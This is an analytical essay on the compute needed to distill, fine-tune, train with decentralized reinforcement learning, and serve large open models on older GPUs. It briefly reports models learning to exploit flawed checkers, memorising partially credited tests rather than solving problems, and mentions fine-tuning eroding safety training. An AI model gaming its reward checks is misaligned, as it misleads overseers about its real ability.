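Early enthusiasm for cheap imitation rested on weak tests. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model, Guanaco, for 24 hours on a single GPU. It reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a popular chatbot test, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the same paper, they warned that such tests were not trustworthy and found that doing well on them did not imply doing well on MMLU, or the reverse.

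Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued against imitation more directly that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tasks the training data covered poorly, the imitations were hardly closer to ChatGPT than the base models were. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than extra imitation data.

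Reasoning distillation weakened that conclusion but didn't refute it. Competition problems have one correct answer, so a student model can't raise its score with a pleasant style, and the s1 result is a large practical gain in ability. But a thousand worked examples contain little mathematics that wasn't already in the trillions of tokens used to pretrain the model. The student probably learned to work through a problem at length, check its steps and try again, which let it make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. The students of 2023 were also smaller, had weaker pretraining and were mostly trained on short answers without the reasoning behind them.

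Thinking Machines makes a more exact argument for the same view. In one experiment, a model improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong, the training provided 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach mathematics, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

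But fine-tuning clearly can add facts and some skills. The news model answered questions about events that happened after its original training data ended, and its accuracy on them rose with further training. The Sardinian model improved at a language that was presumably rare in its original training data. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that small models learned a set of software tools well enough to plan with them from memory, and that they did better than models that had not been fine-tuned but had the tools' descriptions in their prompts.

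However, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that an adapter can store only a limited number of new facts, and that a higher rank raises the limit. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), the rank had to roughly double each time the number of documents doubled, but that test used only 99 documents and one run per setting. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the benefit of a higher rank levelled off by rank 64, while larger base models kept learning better, up to the largest tested, which had 14 billion parameters.

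Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities a model already had. After the training on tools, one of the small models kept only 61% of its original score on general multiple-choice questions, and another kept about 80%. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training too, even if the developer doesn't intend it to.

The two views are fairly compatible once we account for the amount of data. A few thousand good examples can change how a model uses its knowledge, which may help a great deal with problems that have long solutions. Teaching it a new field takes far more text, and the more text a developer adds, the more the job resembles pretraining. A small team with a few servers can therefore specialize an open model, or improve the reasoning of one that has had little post-training. It probably can't turn a mediocre base model into a frontier model.

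### Distilling a closed model

The best teacher models are often closed, and a new developer who wants to distill one needs access to it more than chips. The seller runs the teacher on its own hardware, so the developer needs computing power only to train the student.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) shows how much effort it can take to get access to a model. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers that spread their requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

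The requests focused on programming, software tool use and reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new one within 24 hours.

These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and most of the evidence is in records that only Anthropic and its partners can inspect. Lichtenberg (2026) placed them in a long dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies regularly use on their own models.

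Anthropic also argues that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips, so its findings support the restrictions on chip sales to China that it has long favoured. But the simplest kind of distillation seems to need few of them. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would contain 26 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 3,500 H100-hours and cost about $10,000 at late November's rent. The answers would cost $260,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Anthropic's argument is stronger for companies that train much larger students or use the answers to set up reinforcement learning, which takes far more computing.

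A glut of chips would do little to loosen this limit. Anthropic responded with systems that look for suspicious patterns of requests, stricter checks on new accounts and work on making Claude's answers less useful for training. These measures don't affect a newcomer who chooses a teacher with open weights. If its servers have enough memory to hold the model, the newcomer can run the teacher itself, ask as many questions as it likes and read every probability the model outputs.

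## Reinforcement learning across scattered GPUs

Distillation needs a teacher model that is better than the student. Reinforcement learning can do without one, as long as software can tell a good answer from a bad one. It works as a loop:

1. A group of servers, the writers, runs the current model and produces many attempts at each problem.
2. A checker scores every attempt, for instance by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running tests on a program.
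3. Another group of chips, the trainer, uses the scores to update the model's weights (another word for its parameters).
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the writers, which start on the next problems.

Only the trainer's work resembles ordinary training. The machines that generate outputs do inference, which usually takes most of the computing, so much of the reinforcement learning loop can run on scattered servers.

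### From scores to a training signal

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. In the version that Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = Sᵢ − mean(S)

where Sᵢ is the attempt's score and mean(S) is the average score of the group. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. A single attempt may contain good steps that lead to a wrong answer, but over many attempts such errors tend to cancel.

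If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when trained on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems. It improved much more when the set included only problems it had solved between one and four times in eight attempts.

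The size of each update also depends on the ratio of the probability the current model gives a token to the probability an earlier version gave it. GRPO limits this ratio for good attempts, but not when a token from a bad attempt has become much more likely. With a ratio of 100 and an advantage of −0.25, such a token contributes −25 to the training objective, enough to disrupt the whole update. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio at 4, which reduces the contribution to −1 and made training much more stable.

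### Why the writers can be far apart

No attempt depends on another, so the machines writing them don't need to communicate with each other. They also send back little data. In each round of the INTELLECT-2 run, they produced 4,096 attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens. Even if every attempt reached that limit, the text would total only about 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token, which would take about 4 seconds to send at 1 Gbps.

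The new weights are a much larger file than the attempts. In synchronous reinforcement learning, the GPUs generating attempts stop after each round until the new weights arrive. In the asynchronous version, they keep generating with older weights while the trainer works and the new weights are in transit. Attempts from a slightly outdated model can still be useful for training, whether they are right or wrong.

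Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that weights up to four steps old did not slow learning. The test used answers of at most about 2,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about long tasks. How old the weights can be also depends on the training method. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that on-policy distillation, for example, needs samples from the current student and tolerates little delay.

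The trainer still needs a fast network if it spans several servers. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer made eight updates in about 22 minutes, or less than 3 minutes each. If several servers shared this work, each would have to receive up to 128 gigabytes of gradients per update, which would take 17 minutes at 1 Gbps. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that low-communication methods such as DiLoCo could divide the trainer too, but they did not test this. For a 32-billion-parameter model, though, the trainer may need only a few connected servers.

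### Sending out the new weights

The table gives the time to send one full set of weights, ignoring delays and lost data.

| Model | Size of the weights | 100 Mbps | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 64 gigabytes | 85 minutes | 9 minutes | 51 seconds |
| 106 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 212 gigabytes | 4.7 hours | 28 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |

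At 25 minutes per step, a 3.1-hour transfer would leave the writers more than seven steps behind. It would also be too slow for the trainer to send each writer a separate copy, since fifty copies of the 64-gigabyte file would occupy a 1 Gbps line for about seven hours. INTELLECT-2 sent the file in pieces through relay servers, which forwarded each piece before the rest had arrived. In ECHO-2, a 2026 system described in *Train High, Ship Low*, the writers pass the weights to each other.

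A better solution is to send only the weights that have changed. In reinforcement learning, the updates are so small that most disappear when the software rounds the weights to 16 bits. The usual 16-bit format stores values near 0.01 in steps of about 0.00006. At a typical learning rate of one millionth, one training step moves a weight by roughly 0.000001, so only about one in 60 weights of that size would round to a different value after any step. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which the small changes add up.

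Measurements agree with this estimate. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 0.6 to 1.2% of stored values changed per step in six open models. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found around 1% in several models and up to 2.6% in another. For a model with 8 billion parameters, AuroraRL's system made each transfer 79 times smaller without losing any information. The same reduction would shrink 64 gigabytes to about 0.8, which would take 6 or 7 seconds to send at 1 Gbps.

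Larger models benefit as well. Jiang and colleagues report that sending the full weights of a trillion-parameter model between two of Amazon's cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. In their tests on models from 30 billion to a trillion parameters, sending only the changes was 12 to 40 times faster, even though they assumed that 3 or 5% of values changed. The method requires careful tracking of versions, because each set of changes fits only one earlier version of the weights, and a writer that misses an update can't simply apply the next one.

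LoRA can also shrink the transfer, because the trainer can send only the adapter. An adapter with 0.4% as many parameters as a 32-billion-parameter model is about 0.26 gigabytes and takes 2 seconds to send at 1 Gbps. Reinforcement learning gives a model so little information per attempt that even a small adapter may be able to hold it.

These savings make scattered chips much more competitive for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre. At that speed, scattered chips need to be only about 9% cheaper to break even, compared with an estimated 33% for pretraining in eight groups. Their system processed 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as reserved clusters, though this comparison uses rents from before most of 2026's increases.

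### INTELLECT-2 and its small gains

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, ran the first large public test in 2025. Volunteers used their own GPUs to generate attempts, while a trusted cluster did the training. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part. They used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster.

Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all the writers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. In the main run, the writers then took about 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts for a batch, and the trainer took about 21 minutes to train on it. Because these stages overlapped, the trainer's GPUs were seldom idle.

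Some parts of the system existed only because the volunteers were strangers, who might save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. Each volunteer therefore had to submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations, and trusted machines recomputed a random sample. They could do this up to 100 times faster than the volunteer because they processed a finished answer in one pass.

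The starting model was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The scores barely changed:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 81.5% |

The gain on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's earlier training, which already included extensive reinforcement learning. This is plausible, because scores on the training problems rose significantly. But the researchers did not repeat the run in one cluster, so INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the communication works than that the resulting model is as good as it could be.

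### Why INTELLECT-3 used one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, for two months on 512 H200s in a single cluster, without volunteers' machines. The model is a mixture of experts with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and it starts from an open base model by Z.ai. Senghaas and colleagues don't give a reason for the change, but their description of the work suggests several.

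The company first fine-tuned the model on more than 200 billion tokens, many of them generated by DeepSeek's R1. This stage ran as one job on all 512 GPUs, which exchanged gradients frequently over 400 Gbps links. Once the company had such a cluster, it made sense to use it for reinforcement learning too.

During reinforcement learning, the writers also paused mid-answer when new weights were ready, loaded them and continued the same answer. Without these updates, steps took more than twice as long. At 1 Gbps, sending the full 212 gigabytes of weights would have taken longer than the average step, which lasted 25 minutes. Sending only the changes might have solved this, but the systems that do so at this scale came later.

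The model also practised using software tools. The programming tasks used more than 4,000 sandboxes at once, each an isolated environment where the model's code could run safely. With standard software, the delay had grown to 2.5 seconds per command, so the team built its own system. Coordinating all this across unreliable machines would have been much harder.

Even so, most of the cluster did work that could have been done elsewhere. Of the 60 servers used for reinforcement learning, 16 trained the model and 44 generated attempts. Each of those 44 ran independently, and total output grew in proportion to their number.

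INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 82.0% and 61.5% for Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model. The two models differ in their entire post-training recipes, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. Renting 512 H200s for two months would cost about $5.1 million at the late November price of $6.88 per GPU-hour, or $1.3 million at a quarter of that price.

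### Larger runs across several data centres

In December 2025 Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run so far. The main advances documented in 2026 came from companies and researchers using several data centres, rather than from volunteers. Ruan and colleagues describe Composer 2, a programming model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the code-editor company Cursor. Its training used three GPU regions and four CPU regions, because no single region could hold all the machines it needed, and the training continued through partial outages.

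Nebius' *Prime Intellect* describes a similar arrangement, in which Prime Intellect runs writers on every cluster available to it and gathers their attempts in one place for training. Nebius rents GPUs to Prime Intellect, so it has an interest in presenting the method well. But Composer 2 shows that the division of labour can work for a model more than 30 times the size of INTELLECT-2, though not that a newcomer could do the same over ordinary office connections.

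Scattered chips become more useful as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Leading companies seldom publish this share. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in very large future runs to go to synthetic data and reinforcement-learning attempts. Prime Intellect (2026), which sells tools for turning base models into reliable agents, claimed in June 2026 that this step had replaced pretraining as the hard part of building a strong open model.

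If generating text takes 80% of the computation in reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning makes up a tenth of all training computation, scattered servers could do 8% of all training computation. If reinforcement learning's share rose to half, they could do 40%. In Olmo 3, all post-training took only about 8% of the GPU-hours in the final runs, but leading companies may use a much larger share.

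### Tasks, checkers and long episodes

Cheap GPUs let a model make more attempts at each task, but somebody still has to supply the tasks. An environment is a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a way to score the result. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect calls the cost of simulating realistic settings a bottleneck. A customer-service agent, for instance, may need a database to work with. Developers can cut the cost by including only the records the task requires, but they have to know the task well enough to choose them.

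Brown also expects developers to keep needing human experts, because the most useful environments cover things that models can't yet do well. His company runs a public collection of environments, so he benefits if others share this view. That collection also makes the problem smaller for newcomers. It has more than 500 tasks, according to Prime Intellect's announcement of its model, *INTELLECT-3*, and the environments used for that model are free. They mostly cover subjects with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and programming.

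Even there, checkers make mistakes. Senghaas and colleagues found that simple rules marked a noticeable number of correct mathematical answers as wrong, so they had a second model review the rejected ones. A checker can also reward answers it shouldn't. If a program earns partial credit for passing some of its tests, the model may learn to memorise those tests instead of solving the problem, so Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit. More computing makes such flaws worse because the model gets more chances to find and exploit them.

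In subjects such as law or management, another model may have to grade the answers. A newcomer with experts who can write clear marking criteria would then have an advantage over one with more GPUs.

Long tasks slow the loop. In INTELLECT-3's software-engineering environment, an attempt can take up to 200 turns, in which the model reads files, edits them and runs commands. If each turn took 30 seconds, a 200-turn attempt would last 100 minutes, enough time for the trainer to complete four steps. The team discarded attempts that involved more than eight versions of the model, so very long attempts could be wasted. A long attempt may also end with a single score, which gives little information about where the model went wrong.

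The sandboxes add to the cost because they run on ordinary processors and need their own software and storage. Prime Intellect aims for 256 sandboxes per server, so 4,000 would fill about 16 servers. The software-engineering tasks also used a library of more than 20,000 prepared copies of programming projects.

Small, specialised projects avoid many of these difficulties. Senghaas and colleagues used 884 worked examples and 122 steps of reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web. According to a Prime Intellect claim published by its investor Intel Capital, the finance company Ramp trained a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Opus at finding answers in spreadsheets. Ramp knew the task from its own product and could tell when an answer was right. A newcomer with similar knowledge of one job could train a useful model on a few cheap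 servers.

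## Running the largest open models on older hardware

A newcomer who uses an open model without modifying it needs only inference. Scattered servers suit this work well if each one can hold the model. But the largest open models of late 2026 no longer fit on a single A100 or H100 server, so the age of the chips matters as well as their number.

### Five generations of chips

The next table uses Nvidia's specifications for GPUs sold in eight-GPU servers. FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which store a sign, a rough size and very few digits.

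| GPU | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Low-precision arithmetic in hardware | NVLink, each direction | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 8-bit and 4-bit integers | 300 GB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 8-bit integers, FP8 | 450 GB/s | 700 W |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 8-bit integers, FP8 | 450 GB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | FP8, FP4 | 900 GB/s | 1,000 W |
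| B300 | 270 GB | 8 TB/s | FP8, faster FP4 | 900 GB/s | 1,100 W |

The B200 and B300 have 192 and 288 gigabytes of memory, but slightly less is available in servers. Some A100s have only 40 gigabytes, so a buyer at a liquidation sale should check the memory size.

From the A100 to the B300, memory grew 3.4-fold and bandwidth fourfold. Peak arithmetic grew much faster, from 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to about 13,500 trillion at 4 bits (FP4). Old chips are therefore least outdated at jobs that mostly read memory, such as generating text for a few users.

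### The largest open models

All the leading open models are mixtures of experts, so they need far more memory than dense models that do the same amount of computation per token. The table gives the memory for the weights at 4 bits per parameter and the number of eight-GPU H100 servers (640 gigabytes each) needed to hold them.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | H100 servers at 4 bits | At 8 bits |
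|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 525 GB | 1 | 2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 510 GB | 1 | 2 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 408 GB | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 1 | 2 |
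| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 276 GB | 1 | 1 |

Most of these sizes come from the developers, including Moonshot AI for Kimi K3, DeepSeek for V4 Pro, and the French company Mistral (2026) for Large 4. Xiaomi's figure is for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the predecessor of its current V2.6-Pro. The size of Meta's Muse Spark Open comes from Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). For GLM-5.3, the table uses Z.ai's figure for the GLM-5 family. SemiAnalysis counted about 753 billion parameters in the files themselves.

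Developers increasingly release models in low precision. Kimi K3's expert weights come in 4 bits. V4 Pro's expert weights also come in 4 bits, and the rest of its weights in 8, according to SemiAnalysis. MiMo-V2.5-Pro comes mostly in FP8, so someone has to convert it to lower precision before it fits on one H100 server.

The newest model doesn't always need the most memory. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on benchmarks with about a third of the parameters, and began phasing out the older model. If DeepSeek's tests are right, a newcomer with one H100 server gained a better model within five months without buying more hardware.

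Moonshot kept Kimi the same size in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It released the model's weights in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Kimi K3's actual files are larger than the 1.4 terabytes in the table, which already exceeds the 1.28 terabytes of memory in two H100 servers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* describes the files' format, MXFP4, in which every group of 32 parameters shares a scale. If the scale takes 8 bits, each parameter takes 4.25 bits on average. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with 896 experts each, and the published dimensions imply about 33 million parameters per expert. That gives the experts about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take 1.45 terabytes at 4.25 bits each.

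Moonshot left the attention layers and a few other parts unquantized. These parts have about 55 billion parameters, which is what remains of the 104 billion active parameters after subtracting those in the 16 active experts per layer. At 16 bits each, these 55 billion parameters add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of about 1.56 terabytes.

Three H100 servers have 1.92 terabytes of memory, which leaves 0.36 terabytes for everything else. Two H200 or B200 servers would also be enough, as would one B300 server. Moonshot AI's model card on Dell's website lists a B300 server as the compatible platform.

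At 8 bits per expert parameter, the weights would take about 2.83 terabytes and require five H100 servers. A newcomer would gain nothing from this version, because Moonshot used quantization-aware training, in which the model learns while its weights are rounded to 4 bits. Storing the rounded weights in 8 bits would not restore the lost digits. At 16 bits, the weights would take about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

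### The key-value cache

Besides the weights, inference has to store a key-value (KV) cache. Attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Recomputing them for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the cache. The prompt's keys and values go in first, and each new token adds its own.

For a conventional model, the cache takes

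bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number, each token takes 328 kilobytes, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take 33 gigabytes, nearly half the memory of an H100.

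Developers have worked to shrink the cache. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* gives 890 bytes per token for V4.1 Flash, so the same 100,000-token conversation would take 89 megabytes. DeepSeek says the cache is 437 times smaller than in its first model.

Kimi K3 saves memory by storing data for each token in only 24 of its 93 layers. Each of those layers stores a compressed list of 576 numbers per token instead of full keys and values, which comes to about 28 kilobytes per token across the 24 layers at 16 bits per number. The other 69 layers keep a running summary of the text, which takes roughly 0.2 gigabytes however long the conversation is. A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs about 3 gigabytes.

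Keeping the cache also saves computation when a user returns to the same text. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, but $0.30 if they are still cached.

### Why batching makes tokens cheaper

When a system serves several users together, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them. This saves less in a mixture-of-experts model when there are only a few users, because different users' tokens need different experts.

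If each token picks k of E experts at random, a batch of B tokens uses this share of them:

share = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

For Kimi K3, k is 16 and E is 896. The next table shows how much data, excluding the cache, the chips have to read at different batch sizes.

| Users writing at once | Share of experts used | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 GB | 137 GB |
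| 16 | 25% | 473 GB | 30 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 99% | 1,540 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,560 GB | 1.5 GB |

With 256 users, each token takes 23 times less reading than with one user, compared with 256 times less in a dense model. Real models don't assign tokens to experts at random, and similar texts probably use many of the same experts, so small batches may need a little less reading per token than the table suggests.

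Each extra user also needs memory for a cache, and three H100 servers have little to spare. If they reserve 0.06 terabytes for intermediate results and each conversation has 10,000 tokens, or about 0.5 gigabytes of cache, they could serve about 600 conversations at once. A fourth server could use nearly all its memory for caches, raising the total to about 1,900.

The speed estimates assume that each server holds an equal share of the model's layers and passes its results to the next server, with each server working on a different group of conversations at any moment. They also allow for two exchanges within the server for every layer, at 30 microseconds each, which is Epoch AI's figure for an H100 server. The following figures are upper limits because they assume that the chips read memory at full speed and never wait for anything else. The last column counts only the GPUs' rated power.

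| Eight-GPU servers | Conversations at once | Tokens written per second | Tokens per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with A100s | 600 | 5,700 | 2.1 million |
| 3 with H100s | 600 | 9,100 | 2.0 million |
| 4 with H100s | 1,900 | 26,000 | 4.2 million |
| 8 with H100s | 7,100 | 89,000 | 7.1 million |
| 2 with H200s | 1,300 | 24,000 | 7.7 million |
| 2 with B200s | 2,600 | 64,000 | 14 million |
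| 1 with B300s | 1,100 | 29,000 | 12 million |

Adding a fourth H100 server almost triples output, because it makes room for larger batches. At late November's rent of $2.95 per GPU-hour, a million tokens would cost at least $2.16 with three servers, $1.00 with four and $0.59 with eight. These savings probably explain much of Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more chips. A single B300 server rented at $10.85 per GPU-hour could generate a million tokens for $0.84. For a newcomer with three H100 servers to match that, H100 rents would need to fall by about 60%.

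A single user gets far less from the same hardware. Three H100 servers could generate at most about 90 tokens per second for one person, at a cost of over $200 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $15 per million, and DeepSeek charges $0.60 at off-peak times for V4.1 Flash. A newcomer that only wants cheap text is therefore better off buying it from a provider unless it can keep its own servers busy.

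Speculative decoding can speed up generation when there are few users. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights. If the large model accepts the first three of four drafted tokens, it also supplies the next one itself, so one reading yields four tokens. Kimi K3 would have to read the experts for five positions, which is about 1.7 times as much data as for one token, so it would run about 2.3 times as fast. Moonshot built no drafting layers into Kimi K3, so the operator needs a separate draft model.

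### Number formats that older chips lack

Low-precision weights save memory on any chip, because software can store 4-bit numbers in any chip's memory. They speed up arithmetic only if the chip has circuits for their number format. A100s have no FP8 circuits, and H100s and H200s have no FP4 circuits.

The usual workaround, as in QLoRA, is to convert the numbers to a larger format just before multiplying. For Kimi K3's weights, this conversion is exact. An MXFP4 number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by its group's scale, which is a power of two. If the stored number is 3 and the scale is 1/64, the weight is 0.046875, which the 16-bit format used on A100s can represent exactly. An H100 can convert the stored numbers to FP8 and apply the scales separately.

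Old chips can therefore run the released model with no loss of accuracy, but more slowly, mostly when the batch is large. In tests its developers reported in 2024, MARLIN, a program for multiplying with 4-bit weights, came close to the ideal of four times the speed of 16-bit weights for batches of up to 16 to 32 tokens on a GPU of the A100's generation. The advantage shrank gradually in larger batches, where arithmetic takes up more of the time.

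The A100 falls further behind the H100 when reading prompts. A 10,000-token prompt takes Kimi K3 about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention's comparisons between tokens. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, eight H100s would need about 0.7 seconds and eight A100s about 2.1 seconds. The A100s are therefore three times slower at reading prompts, compared with 1.6 times slower at reading memory. FP8 would widen the gap, since it doubles the H100's peak.

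An A100 can speed up its arithmetic by using 8-bit integers. Integers are evenly spaced, so they handle a mixture of very large and very small values less well than FP8 does. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues measured how much accuracy Llama 3.1 models lost with each format in 2024. FP8 caused practically no loss, and well-tuned 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 1 to 3%. Storing only the weights as 4-bit integers and calculating in 16 bits did about as well as the 8-bit methods. These models were dense, so the results may not carry over fully to mixtures of experts.

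Models released in higher precision are riskier to compress. *MiMo V2.5 Pro FP4 DFlash*, the model card for a converted version of Xiaomi's model, warns that converting the whole model to FP4 tends to hurt complex reasoning and programming. The conversion therefore applies FP4 only to the experts, which hold most of the parameters and are least affected by rounding. Nvidia offers a 4-bit version of V4 Pro in NVFP4, a format its Blackwell chips handle directly (NVIDIA, 2026).

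### Electricity and measured speed

In the estimates for Kimi K3, three A100 servers generate about as many tokens per kilowatt-hour as three H100 servers. The H100 reads memory 1.6 times as fast but may draw 1.75 times the power. An owner who mostly generates text in small batches would save no electricity by replacing A100s with H100s.

Two servers with newer B200 chips generate about seven times as many tokens per kilowatt-hour as three H100 servers, partly because the B200's larger memory allows bigger batches. Older chips therefore suit a newcomer with spare power, such as a university with an underused machine room.

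MLPerf, an industry benchmark whose participants review each other's results, provides a partial check on these estimates. In the April 2025 round, Nvidia's server with eight B200s generated about three times as many tokens per second as one with eight H200s, running Llama 2 70B under strict limits on waiting time. At rated power, that is about twice as many tokens per kilowatt-hour. The estimates for Kimi K3 give 2.7 times the speed per GPU, but the models and working conditions differ so much that the agreement may be luck. Nvidia also ran the test itself, with software tuned for its newest chip.

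### Splitting a model across slow links

A newcomer whose servers are in different places can run one model across them with pipeline parallelism. For each token, a server sends the next one a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Kimi K3 may need several such lists, because its later layers can also use the outputs of much earlier ones. Even ten lists would take about a millisecond to send at 1 Gbps.

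Distance between servers matters more. Suppose three H100 servers in different cities each hold some of the model's layers, with a 20-millisecond delay between servers. Each token requires three trips, because the last server has to send the chosen token back to the first. The trips take 60 milliseconds and the computing about 11, so one user would get around 14 tokens per second, still faster than most people read. If the servers instead split every layer between them, they would have to exchange results 186 times per token, which would take almost four seconds.

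Bandwidth becomes a limit when there is more text to process. A 100,000-token prompt produces 1.4 gigabytes of numbers at each boundary, which take 11 seconds to send at 1 Gbps. Three servers in one building generating text at their maximum of 9,100 tokens per second would need at least 1 Gbps between them, and eight servers running at their own maximum would need about 10 Gbps. Ordinary data-centre Ethernet can handle that, so a buyer of a few servers doesn't need the failed cluster's original network to run Kimi K3.

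Petals, which Alexander Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an extreme version of this idea. Volunteers with consumer GPUs each host a few layers of a model, and a user's computer finds a chain of volunteers that covers all the layers. Each volunteer's computer keeps the cache for its own layers. The user's computer saves what it has sent, so a replacement can rebuild the cache if a volunteer disconnects. Petals ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second. In a follow-up paper, the developers found Petals up to ten times as fast as keeping the weights in ordinary memory.

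Kimi K3 would be much harder to run on home computers. Its weights would fill about 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and a 20-millisecond delay at each card would add 1.3 seconds per token. Servers from a broken-up cluster are far better suited, because each has as much memory as 26 such cards. Strangers who host the model's first layers can also reconstruct the user's text, so confidential work requires machines the newcomer controls.

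### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

A newcomer with a single H100 server could offload most of Kimi K3's experts to the server's ordinary memory. If the server has 2 terabytes of that memory, the GPUs could hold the model's unquantized parts, some cache and about 31% of the experts. The software would copy each of the other experts to the GPUs whenever the model routes a token to it.

The connection between ordinary memory and an H100 carries about 50 gigabytes per second in practice, or 400 for all eight GPUs. Each token needs about 18 gigabytes of experts that are not on the GPUs. Copying them takes 45 milliseconds, so one user would get at most about 18 tokens per second. With A100s, whose connection is half as fast, the limit is around 10. Some programs avoid the copying by running these experts on the server's CPUs.

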